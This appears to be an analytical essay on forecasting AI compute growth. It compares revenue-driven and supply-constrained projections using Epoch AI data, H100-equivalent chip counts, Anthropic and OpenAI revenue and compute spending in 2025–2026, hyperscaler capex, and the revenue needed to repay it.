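# Reconciling Revenue-Driven and Supply-Constrained Projections of AI Scaling

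## What is being forecast, and the two ways of forecasting it

Forecasts of AI scaling estimate how much computing power, or compute, companies will use to develop and run AI models in the coming years. Developers train a model by using thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers until it does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown several-fold a year since about 2010, and bigger runs have mostly produced more capable models. So people who want to predict what AI will be able to do in 2030 tend to start by estimating how much compute there will be.

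A company's spending plan and a chip factory's output plan can imply different amounts of compute for the same year. *AI scaling*, a page of findings from the nonprofit Epoch AI, reports that in late 2026 Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4x a year and OpenAI's about 3x, while the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing only 2.5x a year. At those rates, in three years Anthropic's compute budget would be 64 times larger and the chip industry's quarterly output about 16 times larger. Anthropic can outgrow the industry for a while by buying a larger share of its output, but not forever, and forecasters disagree about which of the two growth rates will change, and when.

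### Counting compute

The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Forecasters measure a training run by its total FLOP. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

Compute figures also depend on the number format. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 1×10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2×10¹⁵ on less precise 8-bit numbers. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to training, gives possibly 3×10²⁶ FLOP in 16-bit terms for the runs behind xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and about twice that in 8-bit. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database of models, does not correct for format. Two published figures that differ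 by a factor of two may therefore describe the same run.

To add up different kinds of chips, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Because H100e is based on peak speed, a chip with too little memory bandwidth or slow links to other chips does less useful work than its H100e figure suggests.

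Forecasters also have to decide which chips to count. Sales are the chips manufacturers ship in a given period, while the compute stock is all the chips installed and working at a given date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of those were running at the end of the year if buyers take one quarter to install chips, or about 12 million if they take two. Epoch AI doesn't subtract worn-out chips, but this makes little difference while shipments from the last two years make up most of the total.

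Sales and stock can grow at different speeds in the same year. Suppose manufacturers sell 1 million H100e in the first year and sales then grow 2.5x a year. Over the first three years, sales are 1, 2.5 and 6.25 million, while the stock is 1, 3.5 and 9.75 million. The stock therefore grows 3.5x, then about 2.8x, and gradually approaches 2.5x growth a year. This is part of why the claims that world compute tripled in 2025 and that new compute is growing 2.5x a year don't contradict each other. Even if sales stopped growing, the stock would keep growing for years.

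Spending is also easy to double-count. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which here means chips, data centers and power equipment. Worldwide AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion renting cloud compute in 2025, but the cost of the chips it used is included in cloud companies' capex, so adding the two figures counts the same machines twice.

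### World, company, run

"Compute" in a forecast can mean the world's, one company's, or one training run's, and writers easily switch between them. At the end of 2025, the world had about 16 million H100e in operation. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, a figure Epoch AI worked out from the 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity the company had disclosed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts the chips a developer rents or uses, whoever owns them. Compared with counting by ownership, this adds chips to OpenAI's total and removes many from Google DeepMind's, because DeepMind's parent company rents out a large part of its chips and uses others for other purposes.

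A company has much more compute than any one training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference (running finished models for users). With 1 million H100e, a developer could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

One identity links the three quantities:

**Training-run FLOP = world stock × company's share × fraction used for the run × speed per chip × duration × utilization**

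Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. Memory bottlenecks and network delays reduce it, and Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. The example below puts numbers into the identity. The world stock is the actual estimate for the end of 2025, the format and utilization are realistic, and the other values are round numbers for illustration.

| Term | Illustrative value | Running result |
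|---|---|---|
| World stock | 16 million H100e | 16 million H100e |
| Company's share | 10% | 1.6 million H100e |
| Fraction used for the run | 10% | 160,000 H100e |
| Speed per chip (8-bit) | 2×10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 3.2×10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Duration | 100 days | 2.8×10²⁷ FLOP |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP |

The answer is about twice the largest run that Epoch AI has estimated, xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP. However, developers have published little about newer runs, and the choice of number format could explain the whole difference.

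We can check the second half of the identity against a real case. In its forecast of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, using 4×10²⁵ FLOP. At full 16-bit speed, those chips would have done about 1×10²⁶ FLOP in that time, so utilization was about 40%.

Three of the six terms (share, fraction and utilization) can't go above 100%. Duration has a softer limit, since a developer whose run lasts more than a year is still using last year's methods. Speed per chip is constant when the stock is measured in H100e, because better chips then count as a larger stock. A training run can therefore grow much faster than the world's stock of chips for a few years, but not indefinitely.

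Uncertainties in the identity's inputs multiply. For a leading developer in 2030, Epoch AI assumes a share of 10–40% of the world's chips and a run of two to nine months. Those two ranges alone make the largest possible run 18 times the size of the smallest.

### The same sum in dollars

A forecaster who starts from money can skip the world stock and the company's share, and go straight to what the company can pay for:

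**Affordable compute = spending × compute per dollar**

As an illustration, let a company spend $10 billion on chips. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* prices an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, so the money buys about 385,000 of them. Nvidia's newer GB300 gives about 2.3 times the performance per dollar, so if the company buys those it gets roughly 900,000 H100e for the same $10 billion. From there the sum goes on as before, with the fraction used for the run, the speed, the duration and the utilization. (Both results are too high for a real project, because servers, networking and buildings cost a great deal on top of the chips.)

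The term to watch is compute per dollar, which rose about 49% a year on average between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI found that it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. A smooth curve fitted to this history will be wrong in most individual years. These figures are also based on purchase prices. A developer that rents pays by the chip-hour, and the hourly price includes the owner's costs and margin and moves with the market. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that rental prices had risen about 30% that year, even as new chips gave more performance for the money. A chip shortage can therefore affect a money-based forecast by raising the price of compute.

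### How fast training compute has grown

The usual historical figure for growth in the compute used by the largest training runs is 4x to 5x a year. It comes from Epoch AI, which collected compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model was notable if, for example, it had a highly cited paper, a record result on a recognized benchmark, or many users.

Some developers publish the FLOP count. For other models, Epoch AI estimates it, either by counting the operations that the model's design and training data require or by multiplying chip-time, chip speed and utilization. For example, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work by a single Nvidia V100 chip for its image model iGPT-L. At 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed 30% utilization, that comes to 8.1×10²¹ FLOP. The best estimates could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the most speculative,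 including GPT-4's, by a factor of 31.

The researchers then fitted exponential curves to the estimates by release date. For all notable models, the growth rate was 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. The interval is narrow despite the uncertain data because growth at that rate over 14 years spans nearly nine orders of magnitude, so errors of a few-fold in individual models barely change the fitted slope. Such errors matter more over shorter periods. For February 2022 to May 2024, the same method gave 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

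Training compute for frontier models, which Epoch AI defines as those among the ten largest to date when they were released, grew 5.3x a year over the whole period but slowed to about 4.2x after 2018. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. Extrapolating from GPT-3, which used 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020, also supports a rate between 4x and 5x. Growth of 4x a year predicts a largest run of 1×10²⁵ FLOP by the time of GPT-4, growth of 5x predicts 3×10²⁵, and the estimate for GPT-4 falls between them. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020.

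That growth came from several terms in the identity. Epoch AI's *Training compute decomposition* estimates that chips got 1.41x faster each year, that developers used 1.69x more of them per run, and that runs lasted 1.53x longer. The three multiply to about 3.6x, a little under the 4.2x measured directly for the same models, because some models lack data on one term or another. Longer runs account for a substantial part of the growth, and run length has the clearest limit of the three.

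The cost of frontier training runs grew more slowly than their compute. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that the cost of a frontier run rose 2.4x a year from 2016, counting energy and the share of the hardware's purchase price that the run used up. If compute rose 4x to 5x a year, compute per dollar must have risen very roughly 1.7x to 2x a year.

### Limits that bind, and the two families of forecast

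How much compute a company can run depends on the smallest of several limits, including the number of chips it can pay for, the number chip makers can deliver, and the number it has electricity to run. Suppose a company has money for 3 million chips, suppliers can deliver 2 million, and its data centers have electricity for 1.5 million. It will run 1.5 million because electricity is the binding limit, and another billion dollars for chips would not change that. If the company finds power for another million, chip supply becomes the binding limit. The limits also affect one another, since money can pay for a power station, though Epoch AI expects a rapid expansion of power to take three to five years from the decision.

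Revenue-driven projections add what investors and lenders will provide to what developers earn, then convert the total into chips using compute per dollar. Some take their figures directly from a company. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, uses OpenAI's projection of its own compute to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Others model investors' decisions. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, investors facing costs of hundreds of billions of dollars fund a larger system, see what its products earn, and then decide about the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because bigger projects take longer to build. Revenue-driven projections mostly assume that chips will be available at about the expected price.

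Supply-constrained projections start from the capacity of factories and power grids. Epoch AI took four possible limits (electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and the unavoidable delays in passing signals through a very large model), estimated how much of each there would be by 2030, and worked out the largest training run each would allow. Its forecast is the smallest of the four. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, works through production, then distribution among companies, then usage, roughly following the identity from left to right. These projections assume that someone will pay. Epoch AI left out a full analysis of investment decisions, so its forecast is what developers could build if they chose to spend the money. Chip supply also depends on spending, because chip makers expand according to the orders they expect.

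Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of reasoning in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment for governments. They judge that compute per frontier model could keep growing at its current rate until about 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chips or energy, but that growth would slow substantially if the investments failed to earn revenue and companies cut back.

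## How developers' revenue turns into computing power

Because developers mostly rent their chips, a forecaster can convert their revenue directly into a number of chips. The company spends some fraction of its revenue on compute, and dividing that sum by the price of chip time gives the chips it can keep running:

**H100e running = revenue × fraction spent on compute ÷ (price per H100e-hour × hours in the period)**

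The fraction can exceed 100%, because a company can spend investors' money as well as its customers'.

### Anthropic's third quarter, worked through

Anthropic published quarterly accounts before its shares went on sale in November 2026. Its revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Sacra, a research firm, puts its compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter at $9.863 billion, or 58% of revenue. For the price of computing power, I use $2.74 an hour, the rate customers were actually paying to rent H100s on October 16, from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

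| Step | Value | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Fraction spent on compute | 58% | $9.86 billion |
| Price per H100e-hour | $2.74 | 3.6 billion H100e-hours |
| Hours in the quarter | 2,208 | 1.6 million H100e |

The price is the weakest input. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, which would cut the estimate to 1.3 million H100e. Both prices describe the open rental market, where Anthropic buys only part of its compute. The company told investors that $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute came under short-term commitments and cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. One of those commitments may be with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a contract that costs $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two data-center clusters and that either side can cancel on ninety days' notice.

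Nobody publishes the multi-year price, but OpenAI's 2025 figures allow a rough guess. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* reports that OpenAI told investors its capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100e, so it probably had a little over 1 million running on average during the year. Its $16 billion cloud bill then works out to about $1.70 per H100e-hour. If Anthropic paid $1.70 for its multi-year compute and $2.74 for the rest, it had about 2.1 million H100e, a third more than the table gives.

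That higher figure is consistent with the one outside estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity. In the same April 2026 memo, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, this implies somewhat more than 2 million H100e by August. OpenAI wrote the memo to persuade investors that it was pulling ahead, so its estimate may be low.

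### What counts as revenue

Companies often announce run-rate revenue, which is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Recognized revenue is what the accounts record for a completed period. The two differ a lot when a company is growing fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, but its recognized revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion. A forecaster who divides a year's compute spending by the year-end run rate will greatly underestimate the share of revenue spent on compute.

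Run rate also has no standard definition. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the period used to calculate it can be a quarter, a month or even one day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own run rate. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as a mixture of actual subscription income and a projection of a year's usage.

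OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently. OpenAI counts only the share it receives, while Anthropic counts the full price the customer pays, according to the Epoch AI newsletter *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, while OpenAI would record $80 of revenue. Both have $80 left to spend on chips, but Anthropic's reported revenue is 25% higher, so the same spending on compute is a smaller fraction of it.

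Cross-investment complicates the figures further. Amazon sells Anthropic computing capacity and resells its models, and in April 2026 it committed another $25 billion of equity, $5 billion of it upfront, according to InterCapital. When Anthropic spends that money on Amazon's servers, Amazon records revenue that began as its own investment. Anthropic's revenue doesn't include the investment, so the formula above still works for Anthropic. But a forecaster who adds up revenue across the industry to measure what customers will pay would overestimate it, because some of the cloud companies' AI revenue is money they or other investors put in. That money still buys chips, but it stops if the investors change their minds, even if customer demand hasn't changed.

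### Growth from 2023 to late 2026

The table gives recognized revenue for Anthropic and run-rate revenue for OpenAI, which doesn't publish full accounts. Anthropic's annual revenue comes from its prospectus, as reported in Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*. I calculated OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2024 and 2025 by subtracting Anthropic's run rate from You and Bye's combined totals.

| Period | Anthropic revenue | Anthropic compute spending | OpenAI run rate, end of period | OpenAI compute spending |
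|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $2 billion | – |
| 2024 | $386 million | – | about $5.5 billion | – |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $6.8 billion | about $21 billion | about $16 billion |
| 2026 | $33.2 billion (nine months) | $18.8 billion (nine months) | about $50 billion (November) | about $50 billion (planned, full year) |

Epoch AI's figures, drawn from press reports, put Anthropic's 2025 compute spending at $4.1 billion for research and training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. They agree well with the prospectus, which gives $4.4 billion for the first nine months.

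Anthropic's compute spending grew far more slowly than its revenue. It spent more than $10 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2023, about $1.50 in 2025, and 57 cents in the first nine months of 2026. Compute spending in those nine months was 4.3 times what it was in the same period of 2025, while revenue was about 13 times as high. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the average growth rate from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026, when spending reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's 3x growth rate matches the increase from its 2025 compute spending to the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI reports for 2026.

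This history is a poor guide to the next few years, because the fraction of revenue spent on compute can't keep falling without slowing the growth of compute. If it stays at 58%, compute spending will grow as fast as revenue. Raising it to 100% would multiply spending by 1.7, but only once. So to keep growing its compute budget 4x a year, Anthropic needs its revenue to grow nearly that fast or investors to cover the difference.

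Revenue did grow at that annualized rate in the third quarter. The preliminary figure of $16.8 billion was 45% above the second quarter's revenue, a rate that would multiply revenue by 4.4 over a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports final growth of 47%, or 4.6x a year. But revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter, or about 36x a year. Annualizing a single quarter's growth gives a bad forecast when the rate changes this much between quarters.

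Most of the 47% growth may also have happened in the spring. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, estimated from the preliminary figure that monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. For example, a company that earned $2.4 billion in April, $3.7 billion in May, $5.5 billion in June and $5.65 billion in each of the next three months would report quarterly revenue growth of about 46%, even though its monthly revenue barely grew after June. Anthropic's reported run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, close to the $68 billion obtained by scaling its third-quarter revenue up to a year, which also suggests that growth was slow.

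Price cuts and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter growth by about $600 million. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to rivals' models comparing well with Anthropic's for a time, customers' concerns about data retention, and perhaps a seasonal dip. He expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

OpenAI's growth stopped more visibly. Its revenue rose about 50% from the second quarter to the third, which annualizes to 5x. Its run rate then stayed at roughly $50 billion for the two months to the end of November, about 20% below the company's expectations, according to Forlini's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report based on anonymous sources. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI said that it was still early in realizing the technology's economic potential and that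 its advertising business was growing rapidly.

### Extending the trend

The simplest way to project revenue is to fit an exponential curve to past figures and extend it. Early in 2026, Epoch AI did this for Anthropic and OpenAI, starting from when each first reached $1 billion in annualized revenue. Anthropic's revenue had grown about 10x a year since then and OpenAI's about 3.4x, so the projected curves crossed in mid-2026. Epoch AI called this an aggressive way to forecast because growth that fast often slows, and noted that Anthropic's growth had already slowed to 7x a year since July 2025.

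Anthropic overtook OpenAI roughly when projected, with a run rate of $47 billion by late May, but within a year the projected revenue levels were well off for both companies. Growth of 10x a year from $9 billion at the end of 2025 gives Anthropic $34 billion by the end of July, almost half below the $65 billion it reportedly reached. For OpenAI, growth of 3.4x a year from about $21 billion gives $64 billion by the end of November, more than a quarter above the actual figure of about $50 billion.

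You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the end of 2025, much as ChatGPT had in late 2022. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT's launch, and growth then slowed to 3x in 2024. On this view, revenue grows in spurts that fade as customers finish adopting each new product, so a trend fitted during a spurt will overestimate later revenue. The number of further spurts depends on what future models can do, which many people want the compute forecast to help them predict.

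The trend fails over longer periods. If Anthropic's compute spending grew 4x a year for four more years, it would reach an annual rate of about $10 trillion in late 2030, roughly ten times global AI capex in 2026. You and Bye similarly note that frontier AI revenue growing 3x a year would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a forecast. Either growth slows before then or AI will have radically changed the economy.

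### Using company plans

A forecaster can instead use the companies' own projections, which draw on information outsiders can't see, such as signed contracts and unreleased products. These projections also reflect what the companies want investors to believe.

OpenAI's projections imply much slower growth in compute than it has had so far. After spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, it expected to spend $121 billion in 2028, lose $85 billion that year, and break even only after 2030, according to SaaStr. That is spending growth of about 1.6x a year, compared with recent compute growth of 3x. SaaStr compares the $121 billion with Anthropic's training costs, so the figure may leave out the compute that serves customers, in which case total spending would grow faster. OpenAI's plan for 30 gigawatts by 2030 implies similar growth in power, about 1.7x a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025,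 although compute would grow faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt.

These plans change quickly. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. As recently as October, it reportedly expected a year-end run rate of $70 billion or more.

Past plans, by contrast, were too low. The Information reported that the two companies had optimistically projected a combined $85 billion of revenue for 2027. In the third quarter of 2026 their combined revenue was about $27 billion, already an annual rate of $108 billion. Anthropic's cost projections also went out of date quickly. SaaStr reports that the company expected its training costs to peak at around $30 billion in about 2028, but if it still divides its compute as it did in 2025, it is already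 spending about $24 billion a year on research and training.

I would treat a company's plan as a decent guide to what it will try to buy over the next year, and a weak guide beyond that. In a filing quoted by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, Anthropic itself warns that it may take on multi-year compute contracts "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized."

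### Estimating the market

The last method ignores past growth and asks how much customers could ever pay. One version starts from wages:

**Potential revenue = wages × share of the work AI does × AI's price relative to the wage**

If wages worldwide come to $50 trillion a year, and AI does 5% of the work at a fifth of the cost of the people who did it, AI revenue would be $500 billion a year. Halving both the share of work and the relative cost gives $125 billion, and doubling both gives $2 trillion. The low case is already too low, since You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion for the generative AI industry's annualized revenue in June 2026. There is little evidence for or against the other two cases.

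Software budgets give a lower ceiling. If businesses spend something like $1 trillion a year on software, AI revenue had passed a tenth of that by the middle of 2026 and is already approaching a fifth. Further growth has to come either from a very large share of software budgets or from money that now goes to wages, so I think wages are the better starting point for forecasts to 2030.

A similar calculation can be run backwards from a company's valuation. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, before it went public, made sense only if the company earned $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40–50%. Reaching that revenue from the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion would require growth of 1.5x to 1.6x a year. If 58% of revenue still went to compute, Anthropic would spend $200 billion to $260 billion on it in 2030. Investors could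 be wrong, but the growth rate implied by the valuation is close to the one in OpenAI's own plan and far below 4x.

An estimate of market size can rule out an extrapolation that ends at $10 trillion, but it doesn't show whether revenue will reach $500 billion in 2028 or 2035.

### When compute limits revenue

All of these methods treat revenue as something that determines compute. But a developer without enough chips has to turn customers away, limit how much they can use, or raise prices. Its revenue is then roughly the smaller of two quantities:

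**Revenue = the smaller of (what customers would buy) and (chips available to serve them × revenue per chip)**

When a developer has less computing capacity than its customers want, its revenue growth mostly measures how fast it got more chips. For example, a developer might be able to serve 10 units of demand while customers want 15. If it doubles its capacity to 20 the next year and demand rises to 18, its revenue grows by 80% although demand grew by only 20%. A forecaster who extends the 80% trend will predict 32 units for the following year, when demand on its own trend would be about 22. Forecasters can also underestimate demand, because a developer that can't get more chips will show slow revenue growth however many customers are waiting.

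There is good evidence that a shortage of compute was limiting revenue in the spring of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capex wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand. OpenAI told its investors the same month that "compute is now a product constraint," and Kim found Claude frequently unusable because too many people were using it. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for $5.0 billion of short-term capacity suggests it thought it was losing sales or research for lack of compute.

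The evidence from the autumn is more mixed. Anthropic's compute spending rose by 78% from the second quarter to the third, much faster than revenue, and if Blodget is right, its monthly revenue hardly changed after July. If a chip shortage had been the main limit on sales, that much extra spending should have let them keep rising. However, higher prices account for some of the increase in spending, and some of the new chips may have gone to research.

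A developer that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices. From October to November, paid use of large models, measured in tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write), rose 79% while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That looks more like competition for customers than a shortage of capacity, though some of the price drop may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. Yet rental prices for chips rose in the same month, so compute was still in demand even as the average price of using models fell.

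OpenAI's flat revenue in autumn is the clearest case of customer demand limiting growth. The company had planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, but its revenue still stalled when customers didn't take to a new model. A forecast based on OpenAI's revenue since September would therefore reflect demand, while one based on Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 would partly reflect chip supply.

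## How far spending can run ahead of revenue

A cloud company pays for a data center a year or more before customers start using it, and then needs several years to earn the money back. How much compute companies can build in the meantime depends on how much cash, credit and investment they can raise against future revenue.

### Capex in 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Four quarters at that rate would come to about $840 billion. The companies' guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

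Companies define capex differently on their earnings calls, and only some include finance leases (long leases that work much like a purchase on credit). Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* therefore adds up cash spending and new finance leases from the filings of five companies, the four above plus Oracle. On that measure, capex has grown 70% a year since GPT-4's release, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025, and would reach $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued. First-quarter spending was $156.1 billion, against a projection of $155.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

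Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter. Companies can also lower their guidance for reasons other than money. Microsoft cut its 2026 figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### Who pays in the meantime

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for data centers with cash from their existing businesses, but that cash is running low. In the twelve months to September 2026, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count had $62 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capex), down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in. Capex of $1 trillion in 2027 would be roughly $350 billion more than the four companies spent in those twelve months.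 Growth in their other profits will cover some of the difference, and they will have to raise the rest.

Large technology companies have started to raise this money from investors. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold bonds due in 2126. The venture investor Tunguz points out that no technology company had sold bonds with such a long term since Motorola in 1997. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October 2026 in connection with a $60 billion plan.

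Developers rely more on selling shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion privately in March 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. Anthropic then sold about $81 billion of shares in its November public offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's first public filing that it had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion.

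Suppliers also finance their customers. Broadcom, which helps to make Google's AI chips, may provide Anthropic with up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors describes an Amazon credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, so the loan grows with the purchase. Some lending goes through separate companies. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom would protect the senior lenders if the chips lost too much value.

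Supplier finance lets a developer order more than its own credit would allow, but it concentrates risk in the supplier. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would lose a customer and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time.

For now, money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to AI scaling. Campbell Hutcheson reached that conclusion in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Microsoft's late deliveries also suggest it. It is unclear how long lenders and shareholders will keep paying if revenue falls behind.

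### Earning the money back

The revenue needed to repay a given year's capex depends on how long the equipment lasts, what the money costs, and how much of each dollar of revenue is left to pay for hardware:

**Yearly revenue needed = capex × (1 ÷ useful life + interest rate) ÷ share of revenue left for hardware**

Tunguz applies this reasoning to $431 billion of capex. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses about $86 billion of value a year, and interest at 5% adds $22 billion. If electricity, staff and other costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, the owners need $180 billion of revenue a year to cover that $108 billion. If the chips last only three years, they need $276 billion.

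The table does the same for the 2026 capex of the four largest companies, using $730 billion (the middle of their guidance), 5% interest, and 60% of revenue left for hardware.

| Useful life | Loss of value per year | Interest per year | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $243 billion | $37 billion | $466 billion |
| 5 years | $146 billion | $37 billion | $304 billion |
| 6 years | $122 billion | $37 billion | $264 billion |
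| 6 years for servers, 20 for buildings | $92 billion | $37 billion | $214 billion |

The last row uses Google's spending as a guide. Google puts about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment into servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years.

A cruder method gives about the same answer as the five-year row. *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn, 2026) starts from about $750 billion of hyperscaler data center capex in 2026 and doubles it to allow for a 50% margin shared between the cloud company and the AI company. The required revenue is then $1.5 trillion over the life of the equipment, or $300 billion a year for five years.

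These sums cover only one year's capex, and each further year of spending requires more revenue. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives $241 billion for 2024, $416 billion for 2025 and $777 billion for 2026. With a five-year life and the other assumptions unchanged, paying for all three years would take about $600 billion of revenue a year. The generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Part of the capex serves ordinary cloud customers, so the gap is smaller than these figures imply, but AI revenue still has to grow severalfold to close it. Revenue would reach $600 billion in about a year if it grew 3x a year, but would take three years at 1.5x. By then, many of the chips bought in 2024 would be near the end of their assumed lives.

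The useful life of the chips is the most disputed input. Tunguz considers a three-year life because Nvidia plans to release a new chip design every year, which makes older chips less competitive sooner. But rental prices for chips rose during 2026 even as better ones came out. Old chips hold their value when new ones are scarce, so a shortage makes the investment look safer than it would in a glut.

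### Ordering too much or too little

Developers also have to order compute before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that data centers take a year or two to build, so Anthropic was already deciding how much compute to buy for 2027. Its annualized revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion. But Amodei said Anthropic would inevitably go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to $800 billion. He said the same would happen if revenue grew fivefold a year, or if the tenfold growth came a year late.

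The example below starts from the same $10 billion. A developer orders compute for two years ahead and budgets 60 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue it expects, close to Anthropic's 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026. It can't serve more customers than it has compute for. Each cell shows the developer's second-year revenue minus its compute bill.

| Order sized for | Compute bill | Demand grows 3x a year, to $90 billion | Demand grows 5x a year, to $250 billion | Demand grows 10x a year, to $1 trillion |
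|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x growth | $54 billion | +$36 billion | +$36 billion | +$36 billion |
| 5x growth | $150 billion | −$60 billion | +$100 billion | +$100 billion |
| 10x growth | $600 billion | −$510 billion | −$350 billion | +$400 billion |

A developer that orders compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold is $350 billion short in one year. Anthropic's $131 billion of cash would cover that for about four and a half months. A developer that orders compute for fivefold growth and gets tenfold makes $100 billion but turns away customers who would have paid $750 billion, and many of them will go to a competitor.

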